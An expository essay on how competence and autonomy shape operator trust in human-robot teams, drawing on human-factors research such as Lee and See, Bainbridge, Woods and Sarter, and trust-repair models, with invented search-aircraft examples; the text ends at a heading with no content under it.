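# Competence, Autonomy and Operator Trust in Human-Robot Teams

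## What trust, competence and autonomy mean for an operator

A human-robot team is at least one person and one machine working on the same task. Such teams search for missing people, dispose of bombs, move warehouse stock and fly reconnaissance. Air forces are now testing uninhabited combat aircraft that would fly alongside crewed ones. An uninhabited aircraft, also called a drone, UAV or UAS, has no one on board, whether a person flies it from the ground or it flies itself. The operator is the person who directs, supervises or works alongside the machine and is responsible for the task.

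Every operator has to judge how far to rely on the machine, and that judgement depends partly on how well it does the job and how much it does without instruction. Researchers disagree about whether these two features give operators separate problems. Some hold that a machine acting on its own raises the same difficulty that autopilots and plant controllers have raised for decades. Others think it calls for a different kind of trust, closer to trust in a colleague. A third group blames the habit of calling the machine a team-mate, which means a partner with its own role and initiative rather than an instrument. Much of the dispute arises because researchers use the same words to mean different things, especially "trust" and "autonomy".

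### Trust and reliance

Later research on robots has often used the definition of trust in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on automatic systems too much or too little. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions are necessary, so someone who watches a demonstration flight over an empty field, with nothing to lose, has no occasion to trust the aircraft.

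Older definitions variously treated trust as an expectation, a willingness to act or an action. The most cited definition of trust between people, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See organised these definitions using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, the operator of a search aircraft believes that its camera can pick out a person from 100 metres up, feels confident in it, plans to let it cover the north slope unwatched, and then does so. In this scheme, trust is the attitude and reliance is the resulting behaviour, such as accepting, checking or overriding the machine.

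Operators' trust in a system often doesn't match their reliance on it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust an automatic system and still not use it, because they have no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Operators also lean towards manual control when they have high confidence in their own skill and low trust in the machine. *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (Ososky, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) describes the reverse case, reliance without much trust. It argues that a soldier might always choose to let a robot attempt bomb disposal because the task is so dangerous, however sure the soldier is of being able to disarm the bomb.

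*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers measure the calibration of trust and the appropriateness of reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often a user follows a machine's predictions. The typical experiment varies how trustworthy the machine is and records how much people rely on it. This shows what operators did, but it is weaker evidence of how they felt about the machine, so the meaning of "trust rose" in a summary depends on what the experimenters recorded.

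Operators can rely on automation too much or too little, errors that Parasuraman and Riley gave their usual names, misuse and disuse, in a 1997 paper on how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. They used a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who must work with it, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost part of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

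### How well trust fits the machine

More trust is not always better, since overtrust and undertrust both do harm. The thesis of Ososky and colleagues is that people should calibrate their trust in a robot, and that designers should not simply try to raise it. An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. Overtrust exceeds the robot's capabilities and can lead to misuse, while undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of them and can lead to disuse.

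Calibration does not fully describe trust, and Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in performance. It is poor when a machine's performance varies widely but the operator's trust barely changes. Specificity can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity is high when the operator trusts each part or mode of the machine on its own merits, and temporal specificity is high when trust shifts as the situation changes what the machine can do.

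An example with invented figures shows how an average can mislead an operator. Suppose an aircraft finds 90% of its targets by day and 60% at dusk, and flies the same number of sorties, with the same number of targets, in each light. Its average is 75%. An operator who expects 75% throughout underestimates the aircraft by 15 points by day and overestimates it by 15 points at dusk. Suppose also that this operator, searching alone, finds 70% in either light. Expecting the aircraft to do better, the operator hands it every search, and the pair finds 75% of the targets. If the operator relied on the aircraft only by day and searched alone at dusk, the pair would find 90% on half the sorties and 70% on the other half, or 80% overall.

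Other operators can join the same example. Each hands over the search whenever he or she expects the aircraft to find more than 70%.

| What the operator expects by day / at dusk | Average expectation | When the operator relies on the aircraft | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% / 75% | 75% | Always | 75% |
| 90% / 60% | 75% | By day only | 80% |
| 80% / 50% | 65% | By day only | 80% |
| 65% / 65% | 65% | Never | 70% |

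The third operator undertrusts the aircraft by 10 points in both lighting conditions. Their average trust is less accurate than the first operator's, but they find more targets. The result depends on whether trust in the aircraft is correctly above or below the operator's own performance in each situation. If trust were measured by a single questionnaire rating at the end of the day, the first operator would pass and the third would fail.

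The operator's view of his or her own skill matters just as much. An operator who knows exactly what the aircraft can do, but overestimates his own success rate as 95% when it is really 70%, will never hand over a search. This is disuse, even though the operator does not undertrust the aircraft. Functional specificity also matters. Suppose that after a poor evening's searching, an operator also stops letting the aircraft hold its own height. The dim light impaired the camera but not the flight controls, so the operator's trust in the flight controls should not have fallen.

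The example uses an expected success rate to represent trust because this makes the arithmetic possible. Real operators do not think in percentages. Lee and See regard trust as ultimately an emotional response, which reasoning and comparison influence but do not determine.

### Trusting a machine to be able, and trusting it to be good

The example treats trust as an expectation about performance, but trust between people usually includes more. Mayer and colleagues, writing about organisations rather than machines, found that three grounds for trust covered most of what earlier authors had proposed. Ability is the skills that give someone influence in a particular domain; a gifted analyst may be trusted with figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the belief that the other person wants to do you good, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is the belief that the other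 person keeps to principles you find acceptable.

Ability, integrity and benevolence can vary independently, as Mayer and colleagues show with the example of a potential mentor. A manager may know the company thoroughly and be known for honesty, but a junior employee may still hesitate to confess a mistake if the manager has no particular attachment to him or her. Predictability isn't enough for trust either. If a boss reliably punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so no one risks bringing bad news.

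It is unclear whether benevolence and integrity apply to a machine. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties whom the truster sees as acting with volition. Lee and See thought automation's lack of intentions was the main obstacle to applying ideas about human trust to it, since loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people. They kept three grounds for trust but recast them as performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. For a search aircraft, performance might be its record of finds, process its method of looking for body heat, and purpose its intended use over open moorland rather than woods. The goodwill in this scheme comes from the designers. Even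 so, Lee and See expected people to attribute motives to machines as the machines became more sophisticated and took on human traits such as speech.

*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a short questionnaire for rating the trustworthiness of a person, a robot or an animal. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman based it on the words people use, cutting an initial list of 62 to 16. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists the 16 words. Half of them, including "predictable", "consistent", "skilled" and "competent", express performance trust, which is trust that the machine is capable and reliable. The other half, including "sincere", "candid", "principled" and "has integrity", express moral trust, which is trust that it is sincere and ethical. A second version has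 20 words and adds benevolence to moral trust.

That second version also has a moral scale called "transparent", which readers could misinterpret. The items in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), which used the questionnaire with a small humanoid robot, show that the word here means genuine, sincere and candid. A machine's transparency more often means how far it shows what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen next, so an aircraft that displays its whole flight plan can be transparent in this sense without seeming sincere.

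Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives an example of a system that would deserve performance trust but no moral trust. A targeting system might find enemy vehicles and guide weapons to them capably and reliably, yet take no account of civilians nearby. A system that strikes less reliably because its safeguards restrain it could deserve more moral trust and less performance trust, and asking which of the two is "more trustworthy" would obscure that difference. Wood adds that trustworthiness also depends on the mission, since peacekeepers may find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy for the same qualities that recommend it to a unit in open war.

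Operators at work may not draw this distinction the way questionnaire respondents do. Participants in the early validation studies read sentences about a robot's behaviour and then rated it, and *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) argues that a measure validated this way may not work reliably when people deal with an actual robot, physical or simulated. A more direct approach is to make a robot fail in each way and compare how much trust it loses. Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, planned such an experiment around a search-and-rescue task, with two failures of equal size, one of performance and one moral. If both failures reduced trust equally, the distinction would have less practical importance for operators.

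### Automation, autonomy and the steps between

Competence is how well a machine does a task, while autonomy concerns who chooses what it does. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe automation as technology that does a narrow, well-defined job in conditions that a designer or operator has set in advance. It may have some latitude within the job but no authority to decide where and when the job applies. An autonomous machine has the capacity and authority to choose its own actions towards a goal without step-by-step control. Lyons and colleagues also expect it to cope with situations it was not designed for.

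A machine's level of autonomy describes how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the operator leaves to it, and how much say the operator keeps. Most machines fall somewhere between full remote control and full autonomy. For example, a drone searching for a walker lost on a moor can pass through the main levels in a single flight.

| Level | What the aircraft does | What the operator still decides |
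|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Goes where the operator steers it and sends back video | Everything, including what counts as a find |
| Fixed route | Holds height and course between set points | The route, and what the video shows |
| Detection aid | Flies the route and marks warm shapes on the video | Which marks deserve a closer look |
| Proposal | Works out a better route and waits for approval | Whether to accept the new route |
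| Veto | Starts the new route after 20 seconds unless the operator objects | Whether to stop it, if the operator notices in time |
| Replanning unasked | Changes its route or search area and reports afterwards | Whether to call it back |

The table is a simplification, because a machine can be highly autonomous in one function and not in another. Lee and See use a well-known division of automation into four types, which are gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. An aircraft could analyse video expertly but still need a pilot for every movement. The type of automation also affects what an operator can learn about it. The operator can compare the aircraft's marks with the raw video without relying on either, but has to let the aircraft replan to find out how well it does so. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason why trust does not fully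 recover when a poor automatic controller improves, since operators who have gone back to manual control no longer see it at work.

The row at which autonomy begins is also hard to identify. An aircraft that always circles a warm shape because it was programmed to is responding automatically, while one that abandons a valley for another after weighing the fading light, its battery and the likely path of a tired walker comes much closer to choosing. The operator may see the same turn on the map in both cases. Lyons and colleagues point out that a pilot who easily accepts an autopilot would probably be alarmed by an autonomous wingman, but they concede that machines are deterministic and that the distinction therefore lies "in the eye of the human beholder". Lee and See's definition of automation includes technology that makes decisions, so it would cover most of the table. Experimenters can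 conveniently pass off a scripted machine as an autonomous one, but this means that results about "autonomous" robots may instead be results about what participants believed.

Competence and autonomy vary independently, and a real machine exists for every combination:

- An aircraft's autopilot is highly competent and has little autonomy. It holds the heading and altitude that the pilot sets.
- An automated warehouse cart of the kind Lyons and colleagues describe is competent and highly autonomous. It chooses goals, plans where to put the stock and keeps clear of people.
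- The ground robots in a survey of 2005, which Ososky and colleagues cite, had neither quality in any great measure. People steered them remotely, and they ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures, not counting the hours or days that repairs could take.
- An early robot vacuum cleaner had autonomy without much competence. It picked its own way across the floor, missed patches and got stuck under the sofa.

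A robot's social appeal also varies independently of its autonomy. Lyons and colleagues mention Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, which can draw warm responses from people despite having no autonomy.

Competence and autonomy can vary separately, but an experiment that compares an old remote-controlled robot with a competent self-directing one changes both at once, so it cannot show which affected the operator's trust. A further complication is that operators respond to perceived competence, their belief about how well the machine can do a given task, and that belief can rest on little evidence. Ososky and colleagues describe an experiment in which people believed a Chinese-speaking robot knew more about Chinese landmarks than an English-speaking one did.

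### Two senses of "distinct"

The claim that competence and autonomy pose distinct problems can mean that the two problems differ from each other, or that one of them differs from the long-known problem of trusting ordinary automation. A finding may support the first claim without supporting the second. In either sense, distinct problems should have different causes, lead the operator into different errors, and need different remedies.

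Suppose the search aircraft misses a lost walker who was in the valley all along. In one version, the operator believed the camera worked as well at dusk as at noon and accepted a report that the valley was empty. This operator misjudged what the aircraft could detect and so believed a bad result. Detection rates for each kind of light might have helped. In another version, the camera worked perfectly, but the aircraft replanned and left the valley half covered. The operator assumed it had stayed and marked the whole valley as searched. This operator misjudged what the aircraft would do without the operator's approval and failed to check where it had been. The remedy might be an alert at every change of plan, or a rule that the aircraft must wait for consent. On paper, misjudged competence and misjudged autonomy pass all three tests when compared with each other. Real operators could still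 blur the two, for instance by leaving the aircraft unwatched in both cases, and one remedy might then serve for both.

The comparison with ordinary automation is a harder test. An aircraft with little or no autonomy might follow a fixed route and turn for home, by a preset rule, when its battery runs low. An operator who does not know the rule will make the same error, marking the half-covered valley as searched, again because of a wrong belief about what the machine will do. The same alert would probably prevent it.

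## The view that autonomy poses the familiar problem of automation

People who think autonomy brings nothing new in kind regard the error over the low-battery rule as typical. Their argument has three premises:

1. Every machine does what people built or trained it to do, however freely it seems to act.
2. Operators have long misjudged such machines, sometimes trusting them too much and sometimes too little.
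3. The mechanisms behind those older misjudgements also explain the errors that operators make with autonomous machines.

If all three premises are true, autonomy may make the familiar problem more common or more serious, but it doesn't create a different one. On this view, an autonomous machine is hard to predict because the operator doesn't know enough about it, just as pilots didn't know enough about their autopilots. The first premise rules out the explanation that the machine has a will of its own.

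The second premise has plenty of support. MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review by an American non-profit research organisation, repeats one writer's view that overconfidence in automation contributed to the crash of an Air Inter A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air safety investigators, blames distrust for other harm, including the long delay in adopting a system that automatically keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), a report from a Washington think tank, notes that the highly automated Patriot air defence system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, and recommends using that experience as a guide to more autonomous weapons. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* criticises researchers for forgetting a generation of work on automation as their interest moved to autonomy.

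The third premise carries most of the argument, and it depends on how the mechanisms work.

### What automation leaves the operator to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about automatically controlled industrial plants. Designers automated these plants partly because they thought operators unreliable, then left operators the tasks they did not know how to automate. That left operators with two jobs, watching the automatic system and taking over when it went wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

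An operator usually has to take over because something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, but skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of watching, the expert may perform like the novice. The expert also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time for this.

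Monitoring an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. The automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

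Bainbridge's most serious objection was that the operator often cannot judge the machine's decisions. If a computer considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no good basis for deciding what is acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. An operator supervising an aircraft that plans searches better than any person could is in the same position.

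### Why the machine surprises people

In Bainbridge's account, operators miss failures, but a machine can also confuse its operator while working as designed. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described such "automation surprises" in a 1997 handbook chapter. Woods and Sarter's *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998) combined evidence from simulators, surveys, incident reports and conversations with airline pilots. The pilots typically asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

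A surprise begins when the crew is wrong about what the automation is set to do. One cause is a mode error, in which a person gives an instruction that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Suppose a search aircraft's console has a single number box, which sets height in search mode and speed in transit mode. An operator who types 60 to set a height of 60 metres may instead set a speed of 60 kilometres an hour. The other cause is an indirect mode change, in which the automation switches mode by itself because of its internal logic, an earlier input or the conditions it senses.

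Crews usually missed the mismatch on their displays and discovered it when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where they thought it would level off. By then they might have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when three conditions coincided: the automation acted without an instruction immediately beforehand, the crew did not fully understand how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about its current and next actions.

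The first of those conditions amounts to autonomy, which makes the research especially useful to the continuity argument. Woods and Sarter wrote of machines' growing "autonomy and authority", and warned that surprises would follow unless operators could see more of what the machines were doing. They did not show how often these surprises led to accidents, and most of the breakdowns they described had no serious consequences because skilled crews recovered. The explanation is also open to dispute. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasted accounts that look for the cause in one person's thinking with accounts that examine how people and machines make sense of a situation together.

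### Better machines, less prepared operators

Mica Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators know less about what is happening, and are less able to take over when needed, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next, and they describe an operator who has lost it as "out of the loop".

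Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* gives three reasons for the loss of situation awareness. People watch less closely when they trust the machine, automation changes the feedback they receive, and they process information less actively when they watch than when they act. Slides from a 2021 event at the US National Academies use a meta-analysis to distinguish people who stop looking and miss the failure from those who don't understand what the automation is doing when it fails, and so intervene wrongly, too late or not at all.

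Despite the conundrum, better automation can make the work safer. To use invented figures, if an aircraft fails in 5% of its searches and the operator notices 80% of the failures, unnoticed failures spoil 1% of searches. If a better aircraft fails in 2% of searches but its more detached operator notices only 30% of the failures, the share of spoiled searches rises to 1.4%. If the aircraft fails in only 0.5% of searches, the share falls to 0.4% even if the operator notices only 20% of the failures. A better aircraft therefore reduces spoiled searches only if its failure rate falls by a larger factor than the operator's rate of missing failures rises.

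Endsley's statement of the conundrum also combines greater autonomy with greater reliability. It therefore supports the claim that autonomous machines pose an old problem, but it cannot show whether autonomy or competence causes it.

### One operator, from good performance to a missed failure

An operator who searches for missing people might use an aircraft that flies a fixed route and marks warm shapes on its video. In her first weeks she compares every mark with the raw video. The marks are nearly always right, so she begins to check one valley in three, and later only the valley where someone last saw the missing person. This is sensible, since her checks have found almost no errors and the ground teams need her on the radio. MITRE's definition of complacency, taken from an aviation incident-reporting system, requires an unjustified assumption that all is well. Her assumption is based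 on a good record, but she gathered that record in dry weather, so the assumption may not be justified in other conditions.

One wet evening, moisture gets into the camera housing and warm shapes grow fainter. The software raises the contrast to compensate, so the display looks normal. After an hour it can't raise the contrast any further, and the aircraft reports that a valley is empty when a walker is lying in it. No alarm sounds, because the camera is still sending a picture, and the operator marks the valley as searched.

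Later a ground team finds the walker's glove there, and she opens the raw video for the first time in weeks. She can't tell when the picture began to fade, so she doesn't know which other valleys need a second search. She takes manual control, but she is out of practice and overshoots the valley twice.

The same thing can happen if the aircraft chooses its own routes. After it has chosen sensibly for six weeks, she stops reading the route log, so she doesn't notice when it leaves a valley half covered one evening. One can explain this without referring to the machine's freedom to choose.

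### Evidence from people at work

Real operators do not always disengage from the task so steadily. In research published in 2018, Nora Balfe, Sarah Sharples and John Wilson studied British railway signallers who worked with Automated Route Setting, a system that had run on parts of the network for several decades. It sets routes from the timetable and decides which late train should go first, but it does not show the signaller which route it will set next. Signallers seldom switched it off completely. More often they set a route before the system could, or stopped it from acting on one section of track.

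The researchers made 24 observations, each lasting 90 minutes, of 21 signallers at eight workstations, and recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing. The signallers, who had all used the system for at least five years, also rated 19 statements about it, such as "I understand how ARS works". On average they spent 48% of their time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling. Intervention ranged from 1% to 19%, and signallers differed widely even at the same workstation at the same time of day.

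Signallers who intervened least were more likely than those who intervened most to say that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more overall. None of the three statements about its competence distinguished the two groups. The researchers concluded that in real safety-critical systems, understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence, which laboratory studies had usually put first.

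That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. All the signallers thought the system performed well in normal running, and they generally thought it performed badly during disruption. Opinions that vary so little can't explain why some people intervene more than others, even if competence matters a great deal to all of them. The main comparison also involved only 13 people, and it tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity. Nine of those 57 tests passed the usual statistical threshold, but about three would pass by chance.

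Even so, the study supports the continuity argument in one important respect. The signallers were experts using established equipment, which the questionnaire did not present as a team-mate, and those who intervened differed from those who did not partly in whether they understood what the equipment was doing. The study also complicates the idea of the complacent operator. Every signaller kept monitoring, none left the workstation for as long as three minutes, and some intervened after watching passively for a while.

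Pilots of uninhabited aircraft describe similar difficulties. For *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large aircraft, five of them from the Royal Air Force. Each recalled one occasion when they had intervened unprompted and one when the system had prompted them. In three of the nine unprompted cases, the aircraft had developed a fault that its system had not yet reported. Pilots most often linked low trust to not knowing enough about how the automation worked. One pilot said they would not have trusted the aircraft at the time "because I don't know what it's doing".

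The resemblance to the airline pilots of the 1990s is striking, but the interviewers set out to study automation surprise and chose occasions when someone had to intervene. The aircraft, though highly automated, also carried out their crews' missions rather than choosing their own. The interviews therefore support the third premise for the aircraft people fly now, but do not test it for more independent ones.

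### When the machine can adapt or choose its goals

When a pilot asks "What is it doing now?" about an autopilot, there is a definite answer, because the autopilot has fixed modes and rules for switching between them that an engineer could look up. If a search aircraft revises its methods after every rescue, an answer that was correct last month may be wrong today, even though the operator has forgotten nothing. If it learned its methods from examples, there may be no written rule to look up. NRC's *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a set of slides on the US nuclear regulator's website, warns that AI copes poorly with many situations it has not learned, and that people struggle to tell whether it is reliable in current conditions. This weakens the first premise. "What people trained it to do" is clear enough in conditions like those of the training, but in other conditions even the designers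 may be unable to predict what the machine will do.

Those who see autonomy as a familiar automation problem reply that these are differences of degree. Airline pilots did not have a complete mental list of modes either, since their training covered a basic set and they learned the rest on the job. Indirect mode changes already depended on conditions that the crew had not noticed. A software update can also change an ordinary machine's behaviour between shifts.

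Proponents of this view can say the same about goals. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, defines autonomy as carrying out tasks to achieve a commander's intent with minimal input and no further guidance. The commander still sets the overall goal, and the machine chooses smaller goals that serve it. An aircraft does this when it decides to search the north slope first, and a railway system does it in a limited way when it decides which late train should wait.

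The reply works well for a machine that chooses how to reach a goal its operator has set. It is less convincing for one that keeps adapting, because operators learn what to expect from a machine through experience, and adaptation can make that experience misleading. Endsley later wrote, in the abstract of *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), that Bainbridge's warnings still apply but that AI has introduced many new challenges, including the difficulty of understanding it.

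Defenders could also make their view true by definition if they define the familiar problem too broadly. If it covers every false belief about what a machine will do, no error of prediction could count against the view, but the same description would fit a manager who misjudges an employee. The view is useful only if it is tied to particular mechanisms. It then implies that operators who stay practised, keep watching and can see what the machine will do next should have little trouble left.

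An operator might still refuse to rely on a competent aircraft because she disagrees with its priorities. Suppose it stops searching for a walker who is probably dead and goes to look for a child in the next valley. Its display shows the change and the reason, and the operator expected it. She thinks the aircraft is highly competent but objects to its choice. A defender of continuity can say that people decided how the aircraft should weigh one life against another, so her disagreement is with its designers. But none of the three mechanisms explains why she won't rely on it, because she has not lost skill, stopped watching or misunderstood a mode.

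## The view that autonomous machines call for a different kind of trust

Some researchers think that doubts about a machine's priorities, like those of the operator who objects to the aircraft's choice of whom to rescue, become central once the machine has enough autonomy. They think operators then need something closer to the trust they place in a colleague. Lyons and colleagues make the case by comparing two machines on which a fighter pilot's life might depend. The pilot treats an autopilot as part of the controls, setting a heading and altitude, and accepts it "without a qualm". The same pilot would probably recoil from flying a dangerous mission accompanied by an autonomous drone instead of a trusted human wingman.

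Lyons and colleagues call this difference "qualitative and real". Their explanation has four steps:

1. An autopilot performs a rigid function, so the pilot can predict what it will do and easily check that it has done it.
2. An autonomous wingman chooses its actions as the mission develops, so the pilot cannot predict or check them in the same way.
3. The pilot and the wingman need each other's actions to complete the mission, and a pilot who constantly checks and second-guesses the wingman loses the benefit of having one.
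4. The pilot therefore has to rely on beliefs about the wingman's intent, above all the belief that it will help when the pilot needs it.

They suggest that people handle such close cooperation with social habits that evolved when humans foraged and fought in groups, and that ordinary use of a machine does not involve these habits. This claim is about the operator, so it does not require the machine to have a will of its own. A pilot could be able to work with a drone only by treating it as a partner, even if the drone were entirely deterministic. The continuity argument's first premise, that every machine does what people built or trained it to do, therefore does not refute this view.

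However, the evidence for the contrast is thin. The brain studies that Lyons and colleagues cite are about people cooperating with other people. To support the pilot's unease, they cite one qualitative study that reported concern about the lack of a "human thinker" in the cockpit. The rest of their argument is a plausible thought experiment.

### When a machine has to seem like a partner

This kind of trust is needed only when autonomy is combined with interdependence, the degree to which human and machine need each other's actions to finish the task. Lyons and colleagues place three examples in a figure that relates these two properties to perceived human-likeness.

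| Machine | Autonomy | Interdependence | Perceived human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paro, the robot seal | Low | Low | High |
| Robots in a manufacturing cell | Moderately high | High | Not required |
| Autonomous wingman | High | High | High |

People do not depend on Paro to finish a job. In the manufacturing cell, robots continually pass work pieces to a person and position them, so the person and the robots have to coordinate their timing. Lyons and colleagues expect people's natural tendency to mirror movements to help, but the worker does not have to believe that the robot means well. The wingman and the pilot are highly interdependent, and the wingman is so autonomous that, in their view, the pilot has to attribute humanness and benevolence to it for them to cooperate. Both interdependence and autonomy matter. The automated warehouse cart is highly autonomous, but it works apart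 from people, so nobody needs a social relationship with it.

Human-likeness means something different at the two ends of this table. Paro's shape and behaviour draw a social response from people whether or not the response is useful. A combat drone may look nothing like a person, and its high position depends on what the pilot would have to believe about it. The figure is a hypothesis about when social habits improve performance and includes no measurements of pilots' beliefs. It predicts that pilots who don't see the drone wingman as a partner will check it more and that the pair will perform worse, which could be tested. Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025), in *Is it me or is it us*, tested a related assumption, that people feel more like part of a team when the machine has more autonomy.

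### What makes a machine seem like a team-mate

Lyons had already worked with Kevin Wynne on a model of how operators come to see a machine as a partner, which Wynne and Lyons set out in *An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness* (2018). Team-mate-likeness is the extent to which an operator perceives an autonomous machine as a team-mate "rather than simply an instrumental tool". It has six dimensions, which the search aircraft can illustrate:

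- **Agency.** The aircraft seems to have the ability and authority to act when and how it chooses.
- **Benevolence.** It seems to want to help the operator, even at some cost to itself.
- **Interdependence.** The operator and the aircraft seem to need each other to find the walker.
- **Communication richness.** It conveys more than status codes, perhaps including social or emotional cues.
- **Synchrony.** It seems to share the operator's picture of the search and to anticipate what she will need.
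- **Team focus.** It seems to invest in the working relationship beyond what the search requires.

All six describe how the operator perceives the machine. An aircraft that announces "I can see you are struggling, so I will take the north slope" might be rated highly for benevolence because a programmer wrote a considerate sentence. The model can therefore help explain why an operator treats a machine as a partner, but a high rating does not show that the machine deserves it.

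Several of the dimensions also fit older machines. The route-setting system that British signallers use has some authority to act, and signallers share their work with it. Benevolence and team focus are harder to find in the literature on autopilots, so the claim that autonomy needs a different kind of trust depends heavily on these two. Early results for them were mixed. Lyons and colleagues report a test with written descriptions of machines in which team focus, interdependence and communication were each separately related to people's commitment to the technology, but benevolence was not among the dimensions listed.

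An operator can see a machine as a team-mate without working with it as a team. Lyons and colleagues regard agency and interdependence as necessary for a human-autonomy team, but not sufficient. The machine must also communicate well and make its intent known, and it and the operator must share an understanding of the task and of each other's strengths and weaknesses.

### A relationship that needs repair

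If trust in an autonomous machine resembles trust in a colleague, operators might lose and regain it in similar ways. In *From 'automation' to 'autonomy'* (2018), de Visser, Pak and Shaw based a design proposal on this idea. They were responding to Peter Hancock's warning that their field, human factors, had to attend to the design of highly autonomous systems. They argued that people were moving from using computers as tools to having relationships with entities that act on their behalf. They urged practitioners to think of these relationships as similar to those between people, and to give machines the ability to build trust and actively repair it.

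Trust repair is something a machine does to raise a person's trust again after an act that lowered it. In *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, Pak and Rovira (2023) count any such act as a violation, whether or not it was intentional. For example, a search aircraft that missed a walker might apologise or explain that moisture had dimmed its camera.

*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) later extended the proposal to cover trust over months and years. Its main addition is "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that grows or shrinks with each interaction. The model draws on John Gottman's research on couples, which identified ways of repairing trust that was too low and dampening trust that was too high. A relationship with plenty of positive equity can withstand a violation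 of trust, but even a small violation may damage one with negative equity. Partners with little goodwill may also want explicit agreements about who does what, while those with more can rely on informal understandings.

An operator's trust can survive a violation without goodwill, though, if she is simply learning from the machine's record. Suppose one operator has seen an aircraft succeed in 19 of 20 searches and another has seen it succeed in 190 of 200. Both put its success rate at 95%. After one more failure, the first operator's estimate falls to about 90.5% and the second's only to about 94.5%. The second operator seems more forgiving because she has more evidence.

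The two explanations make different predictions after a long bad record. An operator who has seen 100 failures in 200 searches would hardly change her estimate of the failure rate after one more, but the equity model predicts that even a small violation could destabilize the relationship. The explanations also differ over acts that carry no information about performance. If friendly conversation made operators more tolerant of missed walkers without changing how many they expected the aircraft to miss, a record of successes and failures could not explain the added tolerance. The 2019 model presents such possibilities as propositions to test and deliberately leaves open how to measure trust.

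Richard Pak, who worked on both the 2018 proposal and the 2019 model, later explained trust repair without assuming a special relationship between operator and machine. Pak and Rovira treat repair as persuasion, an attempt to change an attitude, and apply a general theory of how people process persuasive messages. An explanation works if the operator has the time, ability and motivation to think it through. An apology appeals to emotion, and works if she accepts it at face value. They expect trust restored through careful thought to last longer. In one of their examples, a self-driving car swerves and apologises without giving a reason. The apology succeeds because the passenger sees that the car avoided a pothole and so supplies the missing explanation herself.

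People can change their minds about a tool in the same way, so successful trust repair would not prove that trust in autonomous machines is different in kind. Trust repair can also do harm. If the camera is still wet, an apology that restores the operator's trust leaves her trusting the machine too much. The 2019 model accounts for this with trust dampening, in which the machine acts to lower trust that is too high.

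### How much a pilot can check

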